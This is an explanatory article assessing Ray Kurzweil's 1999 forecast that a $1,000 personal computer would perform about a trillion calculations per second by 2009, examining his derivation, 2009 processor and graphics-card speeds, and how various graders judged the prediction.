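# Kurzweil's forecast of a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 by 2009

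## What did Kurzweil predict, and how did he reach a trillion?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who built early reading machines for the blind and speech recognition software. He has published forecasts about computers since 1990. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that machines would match and then overtake human intelligence during the twenty-first century. The book's separate chapters for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 contain many specific forecasts. Kurzweil later graded 108 predictions from the book, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. One concerns the speed of an ordinary computer.

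In the chapter titled "2009", Kurzweil forecast that a personal computer costing $1,000 in 1999 dollars would perform about a trillion calculations per second. The time line at the back of the book repeats the forecast in the present tense without specifying 1999 dollars: "A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second."

The word "about" makes the forecast approximate. Kurzweil gave no margin of error, but after a series of longer-range projections in chapter 6 he conceded that "I may be off by a year or two". Since he expected speed per dollar to double every year, arriving one or two years late would mean a machine with a half or a quarter of the forecast speed in 2009. The phrase "$1,000 personal computer" is also imprecise. It would normally mean a whole computer, with its memory, disk and case, priced at $1,000. But Kurzweil's endnote supporting the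 forecast refers to "$1,000 of computing", which could equally mean a processor alone or a share of a more expensive machine.

For Kurzweil, a trillion calculations per second was a milestone on the way to matching the human brain. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 20 million billion per second. He expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed around 2020. So he cared a good deal about the cost of simulating a connection, and the 2009 forecast also depends on that cost.

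### Instructions, calculations and FLOPS

A computer runs a program as a series of instructions, each a single step in the machine's own code, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers or jumping to another instruction. Only some instructions do arithmetic, so engineers who care about arithmetic count floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A floating-point number is stored with a movable decimal point, which lets the machine handle very large and very small values. One operation is typically one addition or multiplication of such numbers. A gigaflop is a billion operations per second and a teraflop is a trillion.

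The same chip can have several FLOPS ratings. Peak speed is the most operations it could do if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Sustained speed is what a real program achieves, which is lower, often much lower, because the units spend time waiting for data. A chip that can start eight operations on each tick of a one-gigahertz clock has a peak of 8 gigaflops; if a program leaves half of the units idle on average, it sustains 4. The rating also depends on precision. Single-precision arithmetic uses 32 bits for each number (about seven decimal digits) and double precision uses 64 (about sixteen). Many of the graphics cards on sale in 2009 were several times slower in double precision. Kurzweil didn't specify a precision or say whether he meant peak or sustained speed.

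The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's programs. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, was originally designed to draw images. It has many simple arithmetic units that all work at once, and it does best on jobs that repeat the same small calculation many times.

Kurzweil used the word "calculation" in more than one sense. In his historical chart, a calculation is one addition. In chapter 6, he equates 10 teraflops with "10 trillion calculations per second", so a calculation there is one floating-point operation. When he writes about brains and neural networks, he usually means a neural-connection calculation. A neural network is a program or circuit loosely modelled on connected neurons, and each connection has a strength. To update one connection, the machine multiplies that strength by the incoming signal and adds the product to a running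 total, which takes about two floating-point operations. A trillion neural-connection calculations per second is therefore about two teraflops, so anyone checking the forecast against a 2009 chip has to decide which kind of calculation Kurzweil meant.

### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil based his expectation of rapid growth mostly on history. In chapter 1 he plotted the price-performance of 49 calculating machines from 1900 to 1998, meaning the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. Five of the machines are mechanical, three use electrical relays, eleven vacuum tubes, twelve separate transistors and eighteen integrated circuits.

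He reached each point in two steps. For speed he took the reciprocal of the time the machine needs for one addition. ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, took 0.0002 seconds, so it scores 5,000 calculations per second. For price he took the original cost and converted it to 1998 dollars with the consumer price index. ENIAC's $750,000 becomes $6,265,000, and dividing 5,000 by 6,265 gives 0.8 calculations per second per $1,000. Some of his other entries, rounded:

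| Year | Machine | Additions per second | Price in 1998 dollars | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Analytical Engine | 0.11 | $19,087,000 | 0.0000058 |
| 1946 | ENIAC | 5,000 | $6,265,000 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | 5 million | $31,529,000 | 159 |
| 1982 | IBM PC | 641,000 | $5,064 | 127,000 |
| 1993 | Pentium PC | 10 million | $2,818 | 3.5 million |
| 1996 | Pentium PC | 100 million | $2,080 | 48 million |
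| 1998 | Pentium II PC | 200 million | $1,500 | 133 million |

The first row is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but never finished. Kurzweil dated it to 1900 because he judged that the mechanical parts had become feasible by then. The rest of the data come largely from secondary sources such as online chronologies and popular histories of computing, and the source list for a later version of the chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, is similar. These sources are probably good enough for a graph that spans thirteen powers of ten, since an error of a factor of two in one price barely moves the point.

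The reciprocal of the addition time equals the number of additions per second only if the machine does them one after another. It therefore understates the speed of a processor that performs many additions at once.

Kurzweil plotted the results on a scale where each step up is a multiplication by ten, so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. He fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a formula with powers of the year up to the fourth, whose curve can bend several times. The fitted curve was nearly straight, with a slight upward bend. By his reading, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s.

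He took this as an instance of what he called the law of accelerating returns, his claim that measures of information technology, above all price-performance, grow exponentially or faster whatever the underlying hardware. The reasoning is that each generation of tools helps to build the next. The 1999 book makes the case in words, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, turns it into equations. Let V be computing power per unit cost and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge grows in proportion to power (dW/dt = c₂V). Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is exponential growth:

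W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises and the result is a double exponential. The model is a reason to expect a curve of roughly this shape, but c₁ and c₂ are free constants, so the doubling time has to come from the data.

The forecast needs price-performance to double every twelve months, and the table has less evidence for that than the chart suggests. From the 1982 IBM PC to the 1998 Pentium II, price-performance doubled about every 19 months. Measured from the 1987 Apple Mac II, it doubled about every 14 months. The doubling time falls below a year, to 11.5 months, only when measured from the 1993 Pentium, which leaves about five years of data and three machines. Most of that faster growth comes from a tenfold jump in the listed speed between 1993 and 1996.

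Kurzweil gave a physical argument for his forecast. Moore's law, in the form he used, is the observation that the area of a transistor halves every two years. Twice as many transistors then fit on a chip, and each switches about twice as fast because the electrons have less distance to cover. Together these give a fourfold gain every two years, or a doubling every year. He thought personal computers had lagged behind that rate because for decades they mainly exploited the faster switching and left the extra parts underused. In the 1990s processors began to overlap several calculations at once, a technique called pipelining, which let them benefit from both gains. Neural-network chips would benefit fully from the start, since they consist of many simple units working in parallel. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on both gains continuing for another decade and on ordinary software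 keeping all the extra parts busy.

### Note 4 to chapter 9

Kurzweil derived the forecast in the fourth endnote to chapter 9. He used two separate starting values and a constant yearly doubling, rather than reading a point off the fitted curve.

Kurzweil starts with an ordinary 1998 personal computer, which performed about 150 million instructions per second for about $1,000. Eleven doublings by 2009 multiply that by 2,048, to about 300 billion instructions per second. He then cuts this to around 100 billion calculations per second because, he says, "instructions are less powerful than calculations". He doesn't derive this factor of three, and he doesn't apply it consistently. In a note to chapter 6, he projects the same kind of 1998 computer forward to 2025 but starts from 150 million *calculations* per second, without this reduction.

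Kurzweil writes that $2,000 of neural computer chips in 1997 could perform about 2 billion neural-connection calculations per second, or 1 billion per $1,000. Twelve doublings by 2009 multiply that by 4,096, which gives about 4 trillion per second for $1,000.

Kurzweil's two methods give 100 billion and 4 trillion calculations per second, a fortyfold gap. To reconcile them, he supposes that computers in 2009 will routinely do both kinds of work. He concludes that if even "25 percent of the computations are of the neural connection calculation type", then a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 is reasonable.

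### Does the mixture come to a trillion?

Kurzweil did not write out the average, and the answer depends on what the 25 percent is a percentage of.

Suppose it is a share of money or of machine time. A quarter of the $1,000 buys neural hardware, or the computer spends a quarter of each second on neural work at the higher rate. Then the total, in trillions per second, is

0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1.075

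which is his trillion. Suppose instead that it is a share of the calculations done, which is what the words literally say. Take a job of one trillion calculations. The quarter that are neural go at 4 trillion per second and take 0.06 seconds. The other three quarters go at 0.1 trillion per second and take 7.5 seconds. The whole job lasts about 7.56 seconds, so the machine averages only 0.13 trillion calculations per second, roughly an eighth of the forecast. To reach a trillion on this reading, neural-connection calculations would have to make up about 92 percent of the total.

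Kurzweil presumably meant the first reading, since it yields his number. That reading makes the forecast mainly about neural-connection calculations, which account for a full trillion of the 1.075 trillion, while ordinary computing supplies the remaining 7 percent. In the note that follows, Kurzweil describes the trillion as "particularly of the neural-connection type". The unexplained factor of three hardly matters, because without it the total rises only to about 1.2 trillion. At two floating-point operations per calculation, the total is a little over two teraflops, twice what one would get by counting each calculation as one operation, as he did in chapter 6.

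The result therefore depends almost entirely on the neural figure for 1997, which is the least documented number in the derivation. Kurzweil names no product for it, either in the note or in chapter 6, and gives no series of earlier neural chips to show that their price-performance had been doubling yearly. The $2,000 was also the price of the chips alone, whereas the forecast is for a personal computer, whose buyer also pays for memory, a disk and a power supply. The first reading is less affected by this difference because it puts only $250 of the $1,000 into neural hardware, but it still assumes that an ordinary computer would contain such hardware by 2009.

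The forecast depends just as much on the growth rate. With a doubling every eighteen months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, the same two starting values and the same 25 percent would give about 0.07 trillion calculations per second.

### The forecast against his own curve

The chart provides a separate, simpler check because it uses one unit throughout. Its last point is the 1998 Pentium II, at 133 million calculations per second per $1,000. Doubling every year, the rate Kurzweil claimed, would bring that to 0.27 trillion in 2009, about a quarter of the forecast. Reaching a full trillion by then would take a doubling every 10.3 months. At the yearly rate, the trillion comes near the end of 2010, which is within the year or two he allowed himself, so the forecast and the chart do not really conflict.

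Two years later he published an explicit formula. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in any year as

10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

and the 2005 appendix has the same expression. The constants are easier to grasp from the ends of the century. In 1900 the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00, or −5, which means a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second. In 2000 it is 20.40 − 11.00, or 9.4, which means about 2.5 billion. For 2009 the formula gives 0.6 trillion and for 2010 it gives 1.1 trillion, so this curve comes closer to the forecast than the Pentium II does.

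The formula reaches the forecast from a higher starting point. It gives about 0.8 billion calculations per second for 1998, six times the figure for the Pentium II in Kurzweil's own table. Between 1998 and 2009 its result doubles about every 14 months, slower than the yearly doubling in note 4.

The unit also changes. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes the plot of the 49 machines as showing instructions per second, while the book uses calculations per second. He also explains that the figures from 2000 onwards assume neural-connection calculations, which he estimates cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones. That switch should produce a sudden step in the curve at 2000, worth about six years of progress by his own estimate. The formula instead runs smoothly from additions on desk calculators to connections in neural networks, so its value for 2009 could be a count of either.

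## What could $1,000 buy in 2009?

The forecast was for $1,000 in 1999 dollars, so the 2009 budget has to allow for inflation. The City of Seattle's *U.S. CPI* (2013), which reproduces the official federal series, gives an average US consumer price index of 166.6 for 1999 and 214.537 for 2009. Since 214.537 / 166.6 = 1.288, a buyer in 2009 needed about $1,288 to match $1,000 in 1999. The adjustment makes very little difference, because even an unadjusted $1,000 could buy a computer with a peak speed of a teraflop.

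### Processors

A desktop processor's peak speed is its number of cores (the separate processors on one chip) times its clock speed times the operations each core can do per tick. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), who worked at Intel, give the figures for Intel's Core i7-960, one of the company's fastest desktop chips, in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. It has four cores at 3.2 GHz and a single-precision peak of 102.4 gigaflops, which is eight operations per core per tick. Each core can add four pairs of numbers with one instruction while it multiplies four other pairs with another. Double-precision numbers take up twice the space, so each instruction handles only two pairs and the peak halves to 51.2 gigaflops.

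The same arithmetic works for the rest of the family, using Intel's listed clock speeds. The i7-920, at 2.66 GHz, peaks at 85 gigaflops in single precision and 43 in double. The i7-975, at 3.33 GHz, peaks at 107 and 53. Intel launched the 920 at $284 and the 975 at $999. The faster chip therefore cost three and a half times as much for a quarter more speed, and left less than $300 for the rest of the machine.

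A more typical desktop had a Core 2 Duo. The popular E8400 model had two cores at 3 GHz, for a peak of 48 gigaflops in single precision and 24 in double. Good desktop processors of 2009 therefore ran at roughly 50 to 100 gigaflops in single precision, or a twentieth to a tenth of a trillion calculations per second.

### Graphics cards

Graphics cards had theoretical peak speeds about ten times higher. In June 2008 AMD launched the Radeon HD 4850, under its ATI brand, as the "first teraFLOPS graphics card" (AMD, 2008). It had 800 arithmetic units running at 625 MHz and a suggested price of $199 (De Maesschalck, 2008, *ATI Radeon HD 4850 and 4870 officially released*). Each unit could do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so the card's peak was 800 × 2 × 625 million, or exactly one trillion operations per second. The HD 4870 ran the same chip at 750 MHz, for a peak of 1.2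 teraflops, and cost $299 (AnandTech, *The Radeon HD 4850 & 4870*).

Two faster Radeons were on sale by the end of 2009. The HD 4870 X2 carried two of these chips on one card, and *Monte Carlo simulations on Graphics Processing Units* (2009) lists a peak of 2.4 teraflops and a maximum power of 286 watts for it. The HD 5870, which AMD launched in September 2009 at about $380, had a new chip with 1,600 units at 850 MHz. *Implementation of a Parallel Tree Method on a GPU* (2011) calculates 2.72 teraflops from those figures.

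Nvidia, AMD's main rival, made the GeForce cards. The 8800 Ultra (2007) reached about 0.5 teraflops and the GTX 280 (June 2008) about 0.9, each for about $500, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil's later review of his own forecasts. The GTX 285 followed in early 2009 with the same design and a faster clock. Its peak was about 1.06 teraflops, an estimate scaled up from the Tesla C1060, a version of the chip for scientific work.

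Nvidia's peak figures are harder to trust than AMD's. The GTX 280 has 240 units running at 1.3 GHz, which would reach 622 gigaflops with one multiplication and one addition per tick. The advertised 933 includes an extra multiplication per tick, done in circuits that mainly serve other purposes. Programmers had trouble using it. In the Nvidia forum thread *GTX 260 v. 8800 GT benchmarking with cublasSgemm*, one participant called the 933 "more of a marketing number", and another measured 556 gigaflops in a test made up entirely of multiply-adds, on a card running above its standard clock speed.

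All these figures are lower in double precision, the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists and engineers normally use. The Radeons combine several units to handle each 64-bit number and drop to a fifth of their single-precision speed, so the HD 4850 peaks at 0.2 teraflops and the HD 5870 at 0.54. The GTX 280 drops to a twelfth, or 78 gigaflops, which is only 1.5 times as fast as the Core i7-960. The 8800 Ultra had no double-precision hardware at all. If Kurzweil's trillion had meant double-precision calculations, no single graphics chip of 2009 would have reached 55 percent of it.

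### A complete machine

A graphics card needs a computer to run in. The Kurzweil Library budgets $100 for a motherboard and $300 for everything else apart from the card. The $300 seems low if it has to include a processor, so the budget below uses it for the other parts and adds the price of a Core i7-920.

| Part | Price |
|---|---|
| Radeon HD 4850 (1 teraflop peak) | $199 |
| Core i7-920 processor | $284 |
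| Motherboard | $100 |
| Memory, disk, case and power supply | $300 |
| Total | $883 |

Motherboards for the i7 often cost twice the $100 in the table, and a monitor or a copy of Windows would add more. But the total is $405 below the inflation-adjusted budget, which would cover most of these extras. Replacing the card with an HD 5870 brings the total to about $1,064 and the peak to 2.72 teraflops. With a cheap dual-core processor, a buyer could have had the HD 5870 for under $1,000. Measured by peak single-precision speed, the money was easily enough for a trillion calculations per second, and it had been enough since the summer of 2008.

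### What the cards sustained

Programmers usually test sustained speed with matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two tables of n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers. The chip therefore uses each number it fetches from memory about n times, so its arithmetic units are seldom idle. Few useful programs come closer to a chip's peak speed, so the results are near the highest speed a buyer could expect in practice.

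Early results on graphics cards were poor. The 8800 Ultra reached about 116 gigaflops with Nvidia's own software library, less than a quarter of its advertised peak, according to the university slides *Use of GPUs in Dense Linear Algebra*. Volkov and Demmel (2008), in *Benchmarking GPUs to tune dense linear algebra*, showed that software caused much of the shortfall. They wrote their own matrix multiplication for Nvidia's cards, and it ran up to 60 percent faster than the company's version. They used it to build three standard methods of breaking a matrix into simpler ones, which ran at 80 to 90 percent of the multiplication speed. One of these methods, LU factorization, which is used to solve systems of equations, reached about 540 gigaflops on two graphics chips working together.

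The forum post *Hand-Tuned SGEMM on GT200 GPU 10% ~ 20% improvement of SGEMM* describes a later, faster version of Volkov's code that reached 439 gigaflops on the Tesla C1060 and ran 1.165 times as fast on the GTX 285, or about 510 gigaflops. That is still only half of the GTX 285's advertised peak.

Lee and colleagues made the most careful comparison of graphics chips and processors. They put a GTX 280 graphics card into a computer with a Core i7-960 processor and ran fourteen small programs on each, including matrix multiplication, sorting, image filtering and option pricing, after tuning most of them separately for both chips. The graphics card was 2.5 times faster on average, whereas earlier papers had reported that graphics chips were 10 to 1,000 times faster. In matrix multiplication the card sustained 364 gigaflops, or 39 percent of its advertised peak, and the processor sustained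 94 gigaflops, or 92 percent of its peak. Two of the programs, sorting and a physics calculation from computer games, ran faster on the processor.

Lee and colleagues all worked for Intel, which had no competitive graphics chip. A blogger who signs as mrb objected, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, that they had compared a recent processor with a two-year-old card. This is a fair complaint about the general claim that graphics chips are only 2.5 times faster, but it matters less for 2009, when a customer could buy either chip. The test also favoured the card in one respect, because Lee and colleagues left out the time needed to move data to and from its memory, and they describe their graphics results as an upper bound.

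The Radeons did much better. University of Aizu's *Matrix Multiply on GPU* reports 736 gigaflops for an HD 4850 and 2,140 for an HD 5870 in single precision, or 71 and 79 percent of the peaks it lists. The HD 4850's listed peak is 1,040 gigaflops, so that card probably ran slightly above its standard clock. In double precision, the cards sustained 177 and 475 gigaflops. Nakasato (2010), in *A Fast GEMM Implementation On a Cypress GPU*, reports slightly less for the HD 5870's chip, about 2 teraflops in single precision and 470 gigaflops in double. In single precision, then, one card that fitted the budget could multiply matrices at about twice the speed Kurzweil forecast.

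Reaching that speed took expert work. The Aizu programs are written in a low-level language specific to AMD's chips, and their timings, like those of Lee and colleagues, leave out data transfer. The share of the peak speed a buyer got also depended heavily on the program. At launch, AnandTech's reviewers found that the HD 4870 fell further short of its theoretical speed than Nvidia's new chip did, which is the reverse of the matrix results.

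### When each connection is used once

At two operations per connection, matrix multiplication at 2,140 gigaflops amounts to 1.07 trillion neural-connection calculations per second. The conversion is fair when a network processes many inputs together, such as a few hundred photographs, because the job is then mathematically a matrix multiplication, in which each connection strength is fetched once and used for all the inputs.

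A network that handles one input at a time uses each connection strength once before fetching the next, so memory speed sets the limit. Lee and colleagues give the GTX 280's memory speed as 141 gigabytes per second. A single-precision number takes four bytes, so the card can fetch at most 35 billion connection strengths per second, compared with the 182 billion updates per second implied by its matrix multiplication. The Core i7-960, at 32 gigabytes per second, can fetch 8 billion. These limits apply to networks too large for the small, fast memory on the chip.

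If most of the possible connections are missing, as in a brain, the machine also has to look up which neurons each connection joins. The nearest test in the Intel paper multiplies a mostly empty matrix by a single column of numbers. The GTX 280 sustained 9.1 gigaflops on this test, which is about 1 percent of its advertised peak and equivalent to fewer than 5 billion connections per second. Simulating a brain, Kurzweil's reason for counting connections, would mean updating sparse connections one moment after another, and a 2009 graphics card was far from making a trillion of those updates per second.

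### The PlayStation 3

Sony advertised its PlayStation 3 games console at 2 teraflops, a figure Kurzweil later cited. Sony calculated it in 2005 by adding 0.218 teraflops for the main processor, called Cell, to 1.8 teraflops for the graphics chip, which it developed with Nvidia. Most of the 1.8 came from fixed circuits for tasks such as smoothing textures and blending pixels, which programmers can't use for other calculations. The usual count leaves those circuits out, and the programmable part of the graphics chip probably came to about 0.2 teraflops. By the same count, Nvidia's 8800 Ultra, a newer and larger chip, had a peak of only about half a teraflop.

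The Cell was fast for its time. *RapidMind* (2010) gives a peak of 204.8 gigaflops for the PowerXCell 8i, a later server version with eight arithmetic units, or 25.6 gigaflops per unit. PlayStation 3 games could use six such units, for 154 gigaflops. The server version could also reach 102.4 gigaflops in double precision, but IBM had redesigned it for that, and the console's original chip reached only about a tenth as much. Owners of early consoles could install Linux and write their own programs for the Cell, though Sony blocked them from using the graphics chip's full abilities. The console's programmable hardware totaled perhaps 0.4 teraflops, and people using it as a computer had access to less than half of that.

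### The ordinary PC

Most people who spent $1,000 on a computer in 2009 did not get a teraflop. The Kurzweil Library describes the typical business PC as having a dual-core or quad-core processor, such as an AMD Athlon II or an Intel Core 2 Duo, that did most of its work serially. Many of these machines had no graphics card, only a small graphics unit on the motherboard that could do very little arithmetic for ordinary programs. Such a computer peaked at around 50 gigaflops, 5 percent of the forecast. Laptops at the same price had slower chips and generally a lower peak.

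Even in a PC with a fast graphics card, everyday software ran on the main processor. Word processors and web browsers in 2009 barely used the card's 800 arithmetic units, which were busy mainly when the owner played a game.

### The devices side by side

The table gives each device's speed as a fraction of a trillion per second. Sustained speed is for single-precision matrix multiplication. The last column is half the sustained speed, which gives the rate of connection updates for a network that processes many inputs together. Entries marked "est." are calculated by assuming that the device reaches the same share of its peak speed as the most closely related device tested.

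| Device | Peak, single precision | Peak, double precision | Sustained | Neural-connection calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 2 Duo E8400 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 (est.) | 0.02 (est.) |
| Core i7-960 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| PlayStation 3, Cell only | 0.15 | 0.01 | – | – |
| GeForce 8800 Ultra | 0.5 | none | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| GeForce GTX 285 | 1.06 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
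| Radeon HD 4850 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Radeon HD 4870 X2 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 1.7 (est.) | 0.85 (est.) |
| Radeon HD 5870 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 1.07 |

The two kinds of chip also allow a rough check of the two projections behind Kurzweil's trillion.

For conventional computing, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 300 billion instructions per second, which he counted as only 100 billion calculations. *Intel Core i7 920* (Apong, 2009), published that August, reports results from a synthetic test that counts instructions. The i7-920 scored 68 billion per second, about a quarter of the 300 billion projected, and the Core 2 Duo E8400 scored 24 billion, about a twelfth. Measured from Kurzweil's starting point of 150 million in 1998, these scores imply a doubling every 15 months for the i7 and every 18 months for the Core 2 Duo, compared with the 12 months he had assumed.

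The same projection looks much better when counted in floating-point operations, since the i7-920 peaks at 85 billion per second and the i7-960 sustained 94 billion. The two counts differ so much because some instructions on these chips work on four pairs of numbers at once. Kurzweil had assumed that a calculation takes more than one instruction, but in well-tuned arithmetic one of these instructions does up to four calculations.

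Kurzweil expected specialised neural chips to perform 4 trillion connection calculations per second for $1,000. A PC with one HD 5870, a graphics card made for video games, had a peak of 1.36 trillion, about a third of that. But his projection covered only the price of chips, and on that basis it was closer. For $1,288, a buyer could get about six and a half HD 4850 gaming cards at $199 each, with a combined peak of 3.2 trillion and a sustained speed of about 2.4 trillion.

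Kurzweil's forecast of a trillion required spending only a quarter of the $1,000 on neural hardware, or $322 in 2009 dollars. That was enough for an HD 4870, which could do at most 0.6 trillion connection calculations per second. From September 2009, about $60 more would buy an HD 5870, which could do 1.36 trillion.

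## How did graders judge the forecast?

Kurzweil graded the forecast "Correct" in an October 2010 review of his own record, which The Kurzweil Library hosts. He bases the grade on hardware that people could buy. His parts budget leaves up to $600 for a graphics card, and he names three at roughly $500 each: the GTX 280, the 8800 Ultra and the HD 4870 X2, which he puts at 2 teraflops. He also cites the PlayStation 3, though he grants that most of its capability goes to graphics.

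The list is weaker evidence than it looks. By his own figure, the 8800 Ultra reaches only half a teraflop, which is half the forecast speed. He gives only peak speeds for the other two cards, and in practice Intel's researchers got only 0.36 teraflops out of a GTX 280.

Kurzweil also left out two details that affect the verdict. He dropped the phrase "in 1999 dollars", which appears right after the price in the chapter as reprinted in Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder* (2009). That hurt his case because it lowered his budget by $288. He also omitted the endnote in which he had derived the number, and that helped his case. The endnote's trillion calculations, mostly for neural connections, come to about two teraflops, while the review uses a threshold of one. Even at its peak, the GTX 280 reaches less than half of the endnote's figure, and only the 4870 X2 of the three cards reaches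 it.

### Kurzweil's overall score

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book. He marked 115 (78 percent) entirely correct, including this one, and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning they came true in 2010 or 2011. He judged 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers often quote an 86 percent success rate, which combines the entirely correct and essentially correct predictions.

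Kurzweil had counted fewer predictions nine months earlier. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the 2009 predictions that seemed to be wrong, and Kurzweil replied that the seven were a biased selection from 108. According to IEEE Spectrum, he considered 89 of the 108 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years early and 1 wrong. The first two groups add up to 102, or 94 percent. By October he counted 39 more predictions in the same book. A percentage of this kind depends heavily on how the grader divides the text into predictions.

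### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent test and published the results in 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil*. He had first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Because the grades depended so much on personal judgement, he then looked for other graders.

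He divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers through Reddit and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and worked down the list for as long as they liked, marking each statement true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. They made 531 assessments, an average of 59 per volunteer.

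Armstrong gave the forecasts until 2011 to come true, because he thought Kurzweil had squeezed many of them into a ten-year format. He told volunteers to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have taken a statement to mean, and whether believing it would have left that reader better off.

The volunteers marked 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true (27 and 15 percent) and 46 percent false or weakly false (32 and 14 percent). They couldn't decide on about 11 percent. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, graded more harshly, marking 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. That result deserves less weight because the Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to grade. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

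The main study has problems too. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements, which made up almost a third of the assessments. Dan Luu, a computer engineer who graded Kurzweil and several other futurists in 2022, argues that the pooled percentages are unreliable because the volunteers picked statements arbitrarily. Luu is right that the data are thin, at about three assessments per statement. But Armstrong found only three departures from the random order, and when he weighted each volunteer equally, the totals changed by about one percentage point. The 42 percent is probably a fair estimate of how these volunteers judged the book.

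Armstrong reported his results only as totals, so they don't show how the graders judged the statement about the $1,000 computer. His instructions don't settle it either. The grace period makes no difference, since a $199 card had reached a peak of a teraflop in 2008. The question about a reader in 1999 could be answered either way, because a games company that planned for a trillion calculations per second would have done well, while a company that expected word processors and databases to run at that speed would have been badly wrong.

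### Critics who graded it, and critics who didn't

Two independent graders judged the $1,000 computer. The writer Nader Elhefnawy assessed the chapter's predictions at the start of 2009, in an essay he posted on his blog Raritania in 2012. He ignored vague predictions and required technologies to be refined and cheap enough to spread widely, so prototypes and luxuries didn't count. He listed sixteen failures and five predictions that were "at least partially correct". The $1,000 computer is among the five, with the price converted to $1,300 in 2008 dollars, though he doesn't say which machine he had in mind.

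Luu was harsher still. Of the 59 predictions he could rate, he marked 4 as correct, or 7 percent. He worked from a Wikipedia list that mixes the 2009 predictions with others for dates between 1985 and 2019. On the $1,000 computer he wrote "Undefined. Technically true". He objected that people who know computers don't take peak operations seriously as a measure of performance, and that the forecast would need to define a calculation to be even a bad benchmark.

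The complaint about definition is a fair criticism of the sentence in the chapter, and the endnote only partly resolves it. The complaint about peak speed matters less than it otherwise would, because the HD 5870 sustained twice the forecast speed in matrix multiplication, a real workload.

Other critics did not assess the forecast. In the IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, concentrated on wearable computers, classrooms, three-dimensional chips and cancer drugs. The blogger at Rad Geek People's Daily reprinted the forecast and its endnote, but his comments are about how people chose to use computers. In December 2008, the LessWrong post *Disappointment in the Future* circulated about thirty of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as a warning against futurism, but the list omits this one.

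The best-known attack came from Alex Knapp, who argued in Forbes in March 2012 that the 2009 predictions were mostly inaccurate. Kurzweil replied the next day that Knapp had covered only 12 of the 147. In the part of his reply that appears in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he contests Knapp's verdicts on speech recognition, translating telephones, music software and medicine. He also asserts that his predictions about the capacity and price-performance of information technology "were very accurate", but gives no example. The New Atlantis, which sided with Knapp, pointed to a failed prediction about the effect of cheap computing on the economy. It also noted that Kurzweil had cited a detailed report on his accuracy without mentioning that he wrote it. Neither 33rd Square nor The New Atlantis mentions a dispute over the $1,000 computer.

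Kurzweil has long complained that critics pick out his failures and skip his successes. He has a point about this forecast, because most critics didn't dispute it, and a reader who saw only their articles might not know he had made it.

### Why this one is easier to agree on

Kurzweil, Elhefnawy and Luu give his predictions overall success rates ranging from 7 to 86 percent, but all three accept that the forecast of the $1,000 computer was true in some sense. Much of the gap comes from their different rules for counting, which hardly affect this forecast.

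One such rule covers sentences that make several claims. Kurzweil predicted personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu found only book-sized ones and marked the whole sentence wrong. Splitting a sentence can raise the score instead. Armstrong's list treated "Intelligent roads are in use" and the remark that local roads were still mostly conventional as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, which earned Kurzweil a point. The sentence about the $1,000 computer makes a single claim, so it can't be split.

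Graders also disagree about words that describe how common a technology is. Kurzweil wrote that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", and he defends this by pointing to a few military and specialist products. Luu answers that pilots already had such displays in 1999. They have similar disagreements about "commonly", "routinely" and "ubiquitous" throughout the chapter. The forecast for the $1,000 computer instead specifies a price, a speed and a year. The price matters most because it means a prototype isn't enough, and an ordinary customer has to be able to afford a computer that reaches a trillion calculations per second.

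The sentence still has two vague phrases, and a strict reading of either would reverse the verdict. "A $1,000 personal computer" could mean any machine a buyer could put together for that money, in which case the forecast was easily met, or the typical machine sold at that price, in which case it was wrong by a factor of about twenty.

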